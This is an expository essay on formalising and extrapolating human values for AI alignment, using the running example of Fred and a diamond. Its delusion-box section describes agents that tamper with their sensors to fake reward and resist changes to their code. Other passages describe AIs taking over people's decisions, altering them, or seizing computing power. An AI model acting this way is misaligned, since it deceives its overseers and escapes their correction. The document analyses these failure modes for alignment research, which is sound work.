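*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes using the connections between a person's values. Fred may want tea because it keeps him awake, and want to stay awake because he wants to study. A helper that knows this can predict that he would accept coffee if tea stopped working, even if it has never seen him drink coffee. The approach would help in new situations, where a list of past choices is of little use. But it relies on the plausible normative assumption that Fred derives some of his wants from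 others by reasoning fairly soundly about consequences.

### Teaching by example

Perhaps people could show the agent examples of what they do and don't want. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested building machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then making that happiness the goal of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces instead of making people happy. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would not be fooled by smiley faces.

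Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that telling a smile from a smiley face is easy, but the AI also has to decide which of them to count as a positive example. Suppose its training data consist of three smiles marked "yes" and some frowns, cats, boats and cars marked "no", and it later comes across a molecular smiley face. One rule counts this as a smile and another doesn't, but both fit the training data equally well, so the AI's answer depends on how it generalises.

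A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept divides these into examples and non-examples, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled image can rule out half of the remaining concepts. To single out one concept by examples alone, someone would have to label every possible image.

The universal prior avoids this by favouring simple concepts, and this may be all the agent needs for boats and cats. Yudkowsky argues that the boundaries of a concept like "a good outcome" aren't simple, because they depend on many human values. Some of those values have never come up in the examples. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece contain no information about whether it is murder to switch off life support for a patient whose brain has largely gone, because the Greeks never had to consider it. Yudkowsky's *Complex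 Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) still recommends learning human values in detail and using them as the basis for further reflection.

### Finding Fred in the model

Even if somebody solved all of this and the helper knew that Fred should have the diamond, it would still have to find Fred and the diamond in its own model of the world. This problem is called *ontology identification*. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world.

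The guarantees for Solomonoff induction don't help, because they cover only the agent's predictions of its observations. A program that perfectly predicts Fred's image on a webcam might simulate a person with a brain, simulate only particles with no part labelled "Fred", or use mathematical shortcuts in which no part corresponds to him.

The hidden parts of a model can also affect what the helper does. Two programs might make the same predictions, but the second is 20 bits longer and implies that a billion unobservable people suffer whenever an antiproton is destroyed. The extra length reduces its weight to about a millionth of the first program's. If the helper counts all people equally, saving one antiproton still matters as much to it as sparing about a thousand people, and it may devote itself to protecting antiprotons. A limit on utility would reduce this effect, but no observation could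 correct the belief, because both programs make the same predictions.

A designer could try to avoid the problem by writing the goal in terms of a model that people understand. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers what happens when the agent later finds a better model. Suppose an agent has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic theory at all. Its predictions improve, but it no longer knows what its goal refers to.

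De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model into the new one. The agent matches each state in the new model to the state or mixture of states in the old model that behaves most like it, and gives the new state the utility of that match. A good translation should work in both directions. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would using only the new model. The two models should also predict the same observations.

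De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program matched the two ends with the old ends, the second square with the old second and the fourth with the old third. It matched the middle square about equally with the old second and third squares. So the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

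If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same translation would give the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. This isn't obviously right. The designers may have wanted the agent next to the right-hand end, or two steps from the left, which is now the middle square. We can't tell which from the structure of the two models, because it depends on why the designers chose that square.

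De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It is ad hoc, works only for models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for large ones. His program found several different translations, and he reported the best of ten runs. He suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, since an agent that serves human values may need to do the same.

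### The delusion box

A goal defined by what the agent observes avoids the translation problem, because the agent's sensors stay the same when its theory changes. AIXI has such a goal, since its reward is part of what it observes. But a goal of this kind gives the agent a reason to tamper with its sensors.

Ring and Orseau studied this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors, and the agent can program it to change incoming observations in any way. At first it passes them through unchanged.

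An agent that maximises reward will program the box to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box being real, and suppose it would get an average reward of 0.5 if the box is real and it leaves the box alone. Using the box then has an expected reward of at least P per step, and leaving it alone has an expected reward of at most P × 0.5 + (1 − P) × 1. Using it is therefore better once P is above 2/3, and an agent that has explored its surroundings could easily become that confident.

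Other goals lead to the same result if they depend on observations. An agent whose goal is to see evidence of success can have the box display it, and one whose goal is to predict its observations can have the box show something predictable. Ring and Orseau found only one exception among the four agents they compared, an agent that seeks knowledge. It tries to get observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible, and it learns little from signals it wrote itself. They suggest this kind of agent may be the most suitable for a general AI, but it would have no reason to give Fred the diamond. Ring and Orseau call their results statements with arguments because not all of them have rigorous proofs.

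If the world can also change the agent's program, the reward maximiser behaves like an agent that cares only about survival. It can already give itself the highest reward, so it only has to stop anyone from altering its code.

Dewey's formula doesn't necessarily lead to this, because it scores whole histories, including the agent's actions. A utility function could give a low score to any history in which the helper programmed the box and then saw Fred smiling with a diamond. But somebody would have to recognise every such history, including those where the helper gets the same effect by hanging a photograph in front of the camera.

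Hibbard later proposed basing utility on the agent's model of the world instead, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) argues that these *model-based utility functions* prevent self-delusion. The helper's model predicts that if it programs the box, it will see Fred with the diamond while the real Fred has nothing, so it gives the plan a low value. This needs an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that an agent without one will have simpler problems, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol. That is a fair answer to the worry about accuracy, but not to the worry about ontology, because a model can be accurate about pistols and hair dryers without containing anything the designers could identify as Fred.

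If the helper does find Fred in its model, it can still satisfy its goal by changing him. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when a person isn't fully rational, an agent that maximises the person's reward function does better by taking over the person's decisions. It would be wrong to do so if Fred values making his own choices, but only a reward function that includes this value would stop the helper. (Uncertainty about what Fred wants may give the helper a reason to let him switch it off, but that depends on further assumptions.)

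A related danger is that an AI could alter people to make them easier to please. Hibbard proposes judging the outcome at one time by the values people have at another. If the helper judges next year's world by the values Fred has today, it gains nothing by drugging him into contentment. But it would also give no weight to any values he develops through thirty years of study.

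## Can the tools say how people's values should be extrapolated?

Suppose the helper has correctly inferred exactly what Fred values today. He wants the diamond, he hates Steve and would like him dead, and he wishes he were less hateful. The helper still has to decide which of these wants should count after thirty years of study, and whether the study has improved Fred or merely changed him. To extrapolate Fred's values, the helper therefore needs a standard for good and bad changes as well as the facts about what he values now.

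Some agents don't need such a standard. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a robot called Clippy whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its code. We can make Clippy smarter and better informed, then read the slot to check that it still wants paperclips. Extrapolation only corrects Clippy's mistakes about how to get them, which are like Fred's mistake in asking for the wrong box. But people have no such slot. Their beliefs, desires and habits are tangled and often conflict, so an extrapolation procedure has to produce a utility function for them, whereas Clippy started with one.

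### What CEV's conditions would require

Each condition in the definition of CEV has a rough mathematical counterpart, but the designer always has to make a further choice. The last condition in the table is that the AI should extrapolate people's values in the way they would want.

| Condition | Closest counterpart | What the designer still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Updating on true statements | Which statements, and in what order |
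| Thought faster | Running the same reasoning for longer | Which changes to a brain leave the reasoning the same |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Preferences about one's own preferences | Which preference wins when two conflict |
| Had grown up further together | A simulated society | Who talks to whom, and about what |
| Our wishes cohere | A rule for combining people's preferences | The rule, and a common scale |
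| Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated | A procedure whose result is a recommendation to keep using it | Where to start |

The tools do best with "knew more", since Bayes' rule describes how beliefs should change when someone learns a fact. But Yudkowsky describes a version of Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. If this Fred gives box B a probability of zero, we can't use Bayes' rule to work out what he would believe after learning the truth, because we would have to divide by zero.

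Yudkowsky's example of "thought faster" is a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week to think, he would prefer a simple method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. Logical induction describes a reasoner that improves as it computes for longer, so it might represent the extra week. But Yudkowsky also uses the phrase for thinking *smarter*, for example with more neurons. There are many ways to add neurons to a person's brain, and they may not all lead to the same opinions.

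Becoming the person one wishes to be is harder to fit into decision theory. Suppose Steve's death is worth 5 to Fred and being free of hatred is worth 3. If the two values add up, Fred's best future is one where somebody kills Steve and then cures Fred of his hatred, which scores 8. Yudkowsky left the killing out of Fred's volition because he let the wish to be free of hatred cancel the hatred instead of competing with it. Carlsmith questions this priority, since both are desires and it isn't obvious why a desire about desires should always win. Expected-utility theory is compatible with giving the second desire priority or treating the two alike.

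Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to model people growing up together and influencing each other, rather than the person Fred would become alone in a padded cell. He also wanted to leave out some influences, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. Game theory can help predict what a simulated society would do, but a designer can't use it to decide which influences to leave out.

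The three measures of how an extrapolation can go badly also have counterparts among the tools. *Spread* looks like Shannon entropy, or average surprise. If Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, the entropy is about 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even chance. It is the same if Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting Steve dead. To treat one uncertainty as more serious than the other, the helper needs to know how much each mistake would matter, which is part of what it was supposed to learn from the extrapolation.

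*Muddle* is the lack of a utility function. A man who wants a banana only until he has one would pay a cent to get it and another cent to be rid of it. The axioms of decision theory can show that his preferences are inconsistent, but not which of them to keep.

*Distance* is the hardest of the three to define. Yudkowsky distinguishes conclusions that Fred would accept as soon as somebody explained them, those he would accept only after a long education, and those he would find incomprehensible. Counting the bits needed to describe the later Fred, given a full description of the present one, is an inadequate measure of distance. "Fred after a blow to the head" has a short description, so the blow might count as a smaller change than a university degree. A better measure would have to distinguish explaining something to Fred from merely causing him to believe it.

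### The order of the arguments

If reflection worked like Bayesian updating, the order in which Fred met the arguments wouldn't matter. Suppose he starts with even odds on some claim, and one piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 3 while another halves them. He ends at 3 to 2 whichever comes first.

People don't seem to form their values like this. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. If Fred reads it first, he may find a later book about duty naive and put it aside. If he reads the book about duty first, he may see the novel as a portrait of someone he doesn't want to be. The same two books could therefore leave him with different values, depending on the order in which he reads them. Ten books can be read in 3,628,800 different orders, and a thirty-year education involves far more than ten influences.

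When a scientist's conclusions depend on the order of her evidence, at least one order misled her, because there is a fact she was trying to discover. Carlsmith discusses a view called *idealizing subjectivism*, on which there is no such fact about value. On this view, something is valuable for Fred because an idealised Fred would favour it, so if two idealised Freds disagree, we can't ask which is closer to the truth.

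A designer could average over all the orders, but would have to decide how much weight to give each one. The universal prior would favour orders with short descriptions. Reading the books alphabetically has a very short description, and it's hard to see why that should give it extra influence over what Fred gets.

### Who chooses the idealisation?

Giving people full information is the obvious candidate for a procedure that is right for everyone, whatever they think of it, but a person who knew everything would be nothing like a person. We wouldn't normally consult an all-knowing former ant to find out what is good for an ant. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal, except that it's kind of like happiness,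 and he thinks the patterns probably aren't conscious. The ordinary Joe could instead have a world of puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe says this would be a terrible mistake, but it isn't clear that the ordinary Joe should believe him.

Full information also does not resolve Fred's conflicts. He can know every fact about hatred and still have to decide how much his own hatred should count.

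The designer could instead use the procedure that Fred favours today. This respects his wishes, but he may be torn between several procedures or have chosen one for bad reasons. Some people would choose to lock in their present beliefs and never hear another argument, and nothing could then correct that choice.

We can't settle which procedure to use by asking which one Fred would choose if he were better informed, because we would need another procedure to decide what the better informed Fred would choose. We could instead require that anyone who went through the procedure would recommend it, but this is too easy to satisfy. As Carlsmith points out, one could brainwash Fred into wanting only paperclips and into believing that the brainwashing had enlightened him.

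Extrapolation also has no natural stopping point. Suppose we define Fred's values as whatever ten copies of him would agree on after a thousand years. We could just as well have chosen a hundred copies or a billion years. In practice we can pick a number and accept it, but on this view the number partly determines what is valuable.

Carlsmith concludes that people can't forever try to approximate an idealised self, and have to create themselves, often in the here and now. They can choose to give some hypothetical versions of themselves a lot of authority, but the choice is theirs. He also thinks the vagueness of idealisation may be tolerable, since few people's idealised selves will want, for example, to spend their lives eating bricks. This is encouraging for a designer who only wants to avoid disasters. It is less helpful when a person's idealised selves, with far greater minds, all reject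 something the person values now.

### Three consistent people who don't agree

Even if each person's extrapolation had a unique result, the results could conflict. Suppose that after long reflection, Fred, Steve and their neighbour Gail all have consistent preferences about an empty valley. It can have a forest, farms or a town:

| Person | Forest | Farms | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
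| Gail | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Steve | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

Fred and Steve prefer the forest to the farms, Fred and Gail prefer the farms to the town, and Gail and Steve prefer the town to the forest, so each option loses to another by two votes to one. The group has circular preferences, like the agent in the money pump, although none of its members does. An AI that always followed the majority would replace the forest with a town, the town with farms and the farms with a forest, and then start again.

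Yudkowsky's scheme takes account of how strongly people feel, so it isn't a simple majority vote. Adding up the numbers gives 1.4 for the forest, 1.6 for the farms and 1.5 for the town, so the farms win. But each person's scale is arbitrary. If we measure Steve's preferences from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the totals are 1.8, 1.6 and 2.5, and the town wins, though his preferences are the same. A fair common scale needs an additional principle, such as giving every person's scale the same range, and people disagree about such principles for moral reasons.

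June Ku, who has written a formal specification of an AI that combines people's idealised values, met a similar problem. A commenter on *New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley* noticed that the compromise between people's values depended on how the AI divided the world into outcomes. Suppose we measure disagreement by counting the pairs of outcomes that two people rank in opposite ways. If Fred prefers a garden to a car park and Gail prefers the car park, they disagree about one pair. If we list the garden twice, once with a green gate and once with a blue one, they disagree about two pairs, even if neither cares about the gate's colour. Ku agreed to switch from preferences over outcomes to preferences over lotteries. Preferences over lotteries capture how much each person cares about the difference between two options, but they still don't put different people's preferences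 on the same scale.

### Acting only on agreement

One defence of CEV is that the AI doesn't have to settle every disagreement. If Fred, Gail and Steve all think that flooding the valley would be the worst outcome, the AI can prevent a flood and leave the rest to them. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep options open where humanity's course is unpredictable, and to wait for people to decide.

This is sensible for a newly built AI with a lot of power, but inaction also has consequences. If the valley is already a forest, leaving it alone gives Fred his favourite, although Gail and Steve would both prefer a town. The AI also needs to know how much agreement is enough. If it requires everyone on Earth to agree, one person can stop it from curing a disease.

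Another defence is to let people choose the procedure. Yudkowsky described CEV as an *initial dynamic*, meant to find out what people would like to replace it with. They might choose a different way of extrapolating their wishes, a constitution, or no AI at all. He therefore thought the programmers didn't need to get the first version exactly right. Two days after writing rules for how much agreement different actions need, he decided that the rules might belong in a later version, because requiring compromise could make a bad first version too hard to replace.

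He used the same argument against giving each person a separate extrapolation from the start. People who began with a collective procedure could later choose individual ones, but if they began with individual procedures, they would have no shared way to change how those procedures interacted or to decide who counts as an individual. He worried, for example, that an infant's own wishes might not lead it to become an adult human.

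Asking people to choose a procedure can also bring the old disagreement back. Suppose the AI offers Fred, Gail and Steve a vote between two uses of the valley, and then a vote between the winner and the third use. If the first vote is between the forest and the farms, the forest wins and then loses to the town. If it is between the farms and the town, the farms win and then lose to the forest. If it is between the town and the forest, the town wins and then loses to the farms. Each schedule has a different result, so people who foresee the results will have circular preferences about the schedules too.

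They may be able to escape by agreeing on something fair, such as drawing lots, before they know who would benefit. But the AI needs some procedure to find this agreement. As Yudkowsky put it, "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He accepted that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard, and he didn't mind as long as they all led to somewhere nice to live.

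### Christiano's simulated deliberation

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) turned this sort of idea into a precise goal for an AI. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying values through a process that would find them. Christiano thought his proposal was the first precisely specified goal that an AI could pursue without obviously terrible consequences, but he didn't think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

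The definition starts with H, a mathematical model of one person's brain. The designers record detailed measurements of the brain and define H by a brute-force search for a model that explains the measurements. They then specify T, an imaginary computer with unlimited computing power, and put H in an environment where H can use it. H thinks for as long as necessary and then outputs a number, U. The AI's goal is to make U as large as possible.

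An AI can affect a number whose definition is complete before it acts. Suppose H is a model of Fred. The simulated Fred uses T to work out what the AI does in the outside world, and outputs 1 if it gives the real Fred the right box and 0 if it doesn't. The number is then 1 if the AI's program hands over box B. Newcomb's problem involves the same kind of dependence, so the AI needs something like UDT, along with a solution to UDT's difficulties with logical counterfactuals. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* argues, much as Soares and Fallenstein did, that people could leave decision theory to the AI as well, but the AI would still need a decision theory to start with.

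Nobody has to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to calculate exactly. We can estimate that number well because the prime number theorem implies that about one in 10³⁰ of the numbers in this range is prime. We have no similar theorem for estimating what Fred would write after a very long deliberation.

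Christiano suggested in the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his short summary of the proposal, that ordinary reasoning could be enough for the AI. People can tell without any simulation that U would probably be low if the AI tortured someone. An AI that reasons as well as people do should be able to tell too.

A reader replied with a counterexample. Suppose the designers replace the brain measurements with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from the measurements but practically impossible to turn back into them. They also add an instruction to recover the measurements by brute force. This defines the same U, and people still know that torture would probably make it low, but the AI can't work that out from the definition. It could watch people or ask them, as Christiano suggested, though the reader doubted that people could answer well without a formal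 definition of torture. The counterexample shows that a goal can be precise but useless as a guide to action, though it doesn't show that the original definition fails.

The deliberation might also go badly. Readers of the summary worried that a person shut in a box for a century might become bored, resentful or mentally ill. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power could first create a pleasant environment and a community to work with. But the person could then create perfectly agreeable companions and put off the work indefinitely. Small choices about the first environment could affect everything that followed. Christiano noted that the simulated person would soon realise the situation was hypothetical, and might then care more about hypothetical people. If the person concluded that selfishness was right, the AI might serve the people in the simulation rather than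 those outside it.

Another reader pointed out that the AI would start without understanding human values. It might seize a lot of computing power to find out what U is, and learn only afterwards that it had destroyed things people cared about. A defender thought that an AI clever enough to do this could probably also work out that it should avoid unnecessary damage.

Of the three tools, Christiano's proposal relies most on decision theory, since the AI must act on its expectations about U. Bayesian reasoning, extended to logical uncertainty, would supply those expectations. The proposal also needs something like the universal prior to choose between brain models that fit the same measurements. It adds simulated deliberation to these tools, and works only if the simulated person reasons well and reports the result honestly.

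### QACI's question and answer

A brain is a difficult thing to pick out in a mathematical model of the world. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, use computer files instead. QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval", and Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan* includes it among possible ways to implement CEV. (Orthogonal is the research group behind the proposal.)

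A person receives a file containing a question, works on it for some time, and saves an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the file had contained a different question. The definition has five steps:

1. Consider every world that a universal quantum computer could simulate, giving more weight to those with simpler descriptions.
2. Look for worlds that contain two large collections of data. The designers produce one before the question and the other afterwards, but before they start the AI. The data could include a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's code and an explanation of the whole plan.
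3. Find the question file by searching for pairs of programs. One program splits a state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other puts them back together. Simple, fast pairs get more weight.
4. Replace the question with another of the same length, such as a request for a good scoring of actions. Follow the altered world forwards until an answer appears with the right digital signature.
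5. Read the answer as a mathematical formula that scores each possible action, combine the scores across all the worlds and pairs of programs, and take an action with a high expected score.

As with Christiano's U, the AI tries to guess the result of these steps rather than carrying them out exactly. The answer can also be a formula that contains new questions, so the person can pass work from one interval to the next and deliberate for much longer than any single interval.

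The advantage of QACI is that nobody has to define "Fred" or "diamond" in terms of physics. Orthogonal considers it harder to build an AI that maximises diamonds than one that serves people, because a diamond maximiser needs a definition of diamonds that still works if physical theory changes. QACI only needs to find some data causally connected to a person.

But the search will turn up many wrong ways to find the files. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* acknowledges that a method for extracting data from one world will usually produce garbage in another, but says the correct answers will hopefully still stand out. Suppose the right method has a weight of 0.001 and a million wrong ones have a total weight of 1. If each wrong method favours a different action, each of those actions gets about 0.000001, far less than the right method's action. But if 1 per cent of the wrong methods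 favour the same action, that action gets 0.01, ten times as much as the right method's action.

Wrong answers could agree because the beings in the universal prior who try to mislead its users might copy the question file and attach their own answers. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by preferring the matching states closest in time to a reference point, and by using a signature that would take the AI too much computation to calculate. These design choices are reasonable precautions, but they don't guarantee that the right file will be selected.

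QACI uses a version of the universal prior to find the person, conditions on data much as a Bayesian would, and chooses actions by expected score. It adds a way to ask counterfactual questions about files. It has no standard for what counts as a good answer, and Orthogonal says that if the people answering really wanted to maximise diamonds, the AI would maximise diamonds.

### Kosoy's physicalist superimitation

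In Kosoy's *physicalist superimitation*, which she originally called PreDCA, the AI infers the utility function that the user already acts on, then uses its greater knowledge to pursue it. It doesn't simulate a long deliberation. The proposal rests on a theory that Kosoy developed with Alex Appel and explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

A hypothesis in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* consists of a set of possible physical states of the universe and a joint belief about those states and the results of computations. This lets an agent ask which programs the universe is running. If Fred's mind is one of them, the agent can look for it under very different theories of physics. The framework also requires the agent's goals to be about computations, so whatever Fred cares about must affect which programs run.

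The AI first looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. Its designers and users are among them. It then tries to exclude anything that isn't a plausible user, including beings who might be simulating it. For each remaining agent, it gives a candidate utility function V a weight proportional to

2^(−K(V)) / P(a random policy does at least as well as the agent, judged by V)

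Suppose loving tea and hating tea have equally short descriptions. If only one random policy in a thousand gets as much tea as Fred does, the tea-loving function gets 1,000 times the weight it would if every policy did as well. Almost every policy is at least as good as Fred's at avoiding tea, so the tea-hating function gets hardly any extra weight. The formula therefore has a built-in assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which is the sort of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed we can't do without.

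Kosoy's proposal uses modified forms of all three tools. It gives more weight to simple utility functions, replaces ordinary Bayesian updating with infra-Bayesian reasoning, and has the AI choose the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility. It also adds a way to recognise users and measure how well their actions fit a goal. But if Fred's hatred of Steve explains much of Fred's behaviour, the best-fitting utility function may include Steve's death as a goal. Fred's hope of outgrowing his hatred would count only if it also showed up strongly in his behaviour. The proposal avoids the arbitrary choices involved in a thousand-year reflection, but leaves out much of what CEV was meant to include.

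### Armstrong's partial preferences

In a research agenda published in 2019, Stuart Armstrong tried to build a utility function from the conflicting preferences people already have. He started with *partial preferences*, which are comparisons people make within small mental models. For example, Fred may imagine a wet afternoon and think tea would be nicer than coffee, without considering anything else.

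The AI would collect these comparisons and weight them by how strongly Fred holds them. For unfamiliar situations, it would use what he would say after a short description, not after years of argument. His preferences about his own preferences would then change some of the weights. Finally, the AI would combine everything into a single utility function.

Suppose Fred's wish for Steve's death has a weight of 4 and his belief that killing is wrong has a weight of 3, so on balance he favours the killing. If his wish to be less hateful halves the first weight, to 2, he opposes the killing. If it reduces the first weight by only a fifth, to 3.2, he still favours it. Whether Steve lives could therefore depend on the rule the designers chose for how much one preference can change another.

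Armstrong wanted to combine preferences into a result that was good enough and stayed fairly close to what people want now. He didn't claim that there was a uniquely correct way to do this. Staying close to current preferences avoids the worst problems of long reflection, because the AI never has to trust a version of Fred that the present Fred couldn't understand. But it may preserve mistakes that only a long education would correct.

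Armstrong's method uses expected utility to act on the finished function, and it could use Bayesian inference to estimate the partial preferences. It doesn't specifically need the universal prior. It adds rules for combining preferences. It also assumes that an AI can identify a comparison in Fred's head, which is difficult because neurons don't have labels.

### Does extrapolation need a theory of philosophy?

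Christiano's proposal and QACI both rely on simulated or hypothetical people to do philosophy well. Dai has long argued that nobody knows what doing philosophy well involves, and that this is a serious gap in plans for safe AI. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) considers several accounts of philosophy, including one that describes it as a slow but very general way to work on problems that have no established method. If we understood how philosophy works, we might be able to tell whether a simulated person was making progress or going wrong.

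Dai pointed out to Yudkowsky that people can recognise a valid proof much more easily than a correct philosophical answer. If a simulated mathematician produced a proof after a thousand years, it wouldn't matter whether he had been bored or lonely, but it might matter a great deal if a simulated Fred produced a moral theory.

One possible test of persuasion is whether it would have worked for any conclusion. If an orator could convince Fred of anything, Fred's agreement is no evidence that the orator is right. The test agrees with Bayes' rule, but Carlsmith finds that it works poorly for values. Fred would have loved a different home town if he had grown up there, but few people would call his attachment to his own home town brainwashing. Some messages, perhaps including the novel that creates egoists, might also work only because of their particular content and still be a kind of manipulation.

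People may not want to reflect. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, which presents Ku's design, suggested that moral views depend heavily on the status games people play. Many people may be in games that make them want to freeze their views. An AI that respects this wish will extrapolate nothing for them, while an AI that overrides it needs a reason to think that reflection is good for people who reject it. The commenter liked that Christiano's proposal assumes less about the nature of morality than Ku's, but the person in Christiano's simulation could also decide to stop reflecting.

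There is a reasonable case for going ahead without a theory of philosophy. People invented probability theory without one, and Bernoulli corrected the older theory of gambling. The simulated people could study philosophical reasoning first and use what they learned to improve their deliberation. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* had this in mind when describing the initial program's role as basic philosophical research "that we don't understand how to do". The designers would then focus on safeguards for the research and leave its conclusions open.

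But the people who made progress in the past lived among others who disagreed with them, and events sometimes proved them wrong. A simulated researcher with unlimited computing power could choose every colleague and never meet an unwelcome surprise. Designers might not need a complete theory of good reasoning if they had evidence that simulated communities of this kind usually notice and correct their mistakes, but no such community has existed to study.

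## What would justify trusting the agent's extrapolation?

Suppose the designers build a helper that follows one of these procedures anyway. Before they let it act on what Fred would want after thirty years of study, they need a reason to believe that it extrapolates his values correctly. They can't compare its answer with Fred's, because he hasn't done the studying. Their reasons have to come from how the helper works, how well it does in cases people can check, and whether anyone can stop it if it is wrong.

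### A target weaker than perfection

Every physical machine fails in a bad enough environment, so nobody could prove that the AI will always succeed. Rayhawk therefore set a weaker target, which was for the AI to recover from disturbances about as well as it would if its designers had planned for each one.

For example, Fred might lose his voice, a case the designers never considered. If they had, they would have told the helper to give him a pen and paper. The helper meets the target if it thinks of doing this itself. If a meteorite destroys Fred's house and no planning could have saved it, the loss doesn't count against the helper.

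Rayhawk thought a proof would have to show that the AI is highly likely to learn enough about its designers to reproduce most of the reasoning they would have done, without anything going terribly wrong before then. He said safety engineering is easier while the AI isn't yet trying to influence anything outside its computer, because a digital computer is a nearly deterministic environment.

Meeting this target still requires some extrapolation, since the designers never made a plan for Fred's lost voice. But the plan they would have made is much easier to predict than the result of thirty years of study. A helper that meets the target will share its designers' faults. If they would have told it to ignore a man who can't speak, it can ignore Fred and still meet the target.

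### A small checker under a large search

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to check that answer. The check works even if the person who suggested those numbers guessed.

Coq, the proof assistant in Rayhawk's analogy, uses a small kernel to check formal proofs. Each step in a proof must follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, so the kernel can check the steps one by one. The routines that search for proofs are unverified, but their mistakes can only waste time or produce a proof that the kernel rejects.

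A helper with this structure would have a large, unverified part that invents plans and a small, verified part that rejects the bad ones. But its checker would need a definition of what Fred would want that is as exact as the definition of a valid proof in Coq's kernel. The search must also do no harm before the checker runs. A failed search for a proof is harmless, but a planner that talks to Fred while it searches could change his mind before it has a plan to check.

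The checker can't be perfect either. Suppose it could tell, for any program, whether the program would ever hand Fred an empty box. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P without showing its output and then, if P finishes, hands Fred an empty box. We could then use the checker's verdict on the new program to learn whether P ever finishes. No method can determine this for every program, so a perfect checker can't exist. Rice's theorem generalises this argument, which is why Rayhawk warned against looking for universally perfect rules for approximation.

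If the helper wants to replace a slow method with a faster one, no rule will correctly sort every candidate into safe and unsafe. The helper can still accept only candidates with a proof of safety, but it will then reject some that are safe. The theorem is less of a problem for the designers, because they can write one particular program together with its proof instead of judging arbitrary programs.

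### Three gaps between a proof and a good outcome

Even if the designers prove that the helper's algorithm always follows their definition of Fred's volition, Fred could still end up with the wrong box.

The program may differ from the algorithm in the proof. The proof might treat scores as ordinary whole numbers, while the program stores each one in eight bits and can't represent a number above 127. If the best plan has one benefit worth 100 and another worth 50, the program may record their total as −106 and reject the plan. The designers can prevent such errors by also proving that the program and the software that translates it for the machine are correct.

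The program also runs on a physical machine, and any proof about its effects depends on assumptions about the physical world. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant, and a proof about the simulated board would not have covered the radio.

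Proof can't close the gap between a program and the world, but measurement and testing can narrow it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a simple way to estimate what remains. If a proof covers n steps, and the model of the world is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the guarantee holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

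Thirty years of daily decisions is about 10,950 steps. Over that many steps, this lower limit is only about 0.33 if ε is one in 10,000, but about 0.99 if ε is one in a million.

Finally, the formal definition may differ from what people meant. Yudkowsky considers an AI that works "as designed, but not as planned". For example, the designers might define Fred's volition as whatever he would choose after thirty years of simulated study, and the simulation might wear him down until he agrees with his teachers. The AI could then follow the definition exactly and still give Fred something he would never have wanted.

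No proof can show that the formal definition matches what its designers meant, because a proof can only connect one formal statement to another. If they proved it equivalent to a second definition that seems closer to what they meant, they would still need a reason to think the second one is right, and the same would be true of a third. Proofs can still expose mistakes. If somebody proves that the definition would have the helper drug Fred in some situation, people can see that the definition is wrong. But such cases may exist even if nobody finds one.

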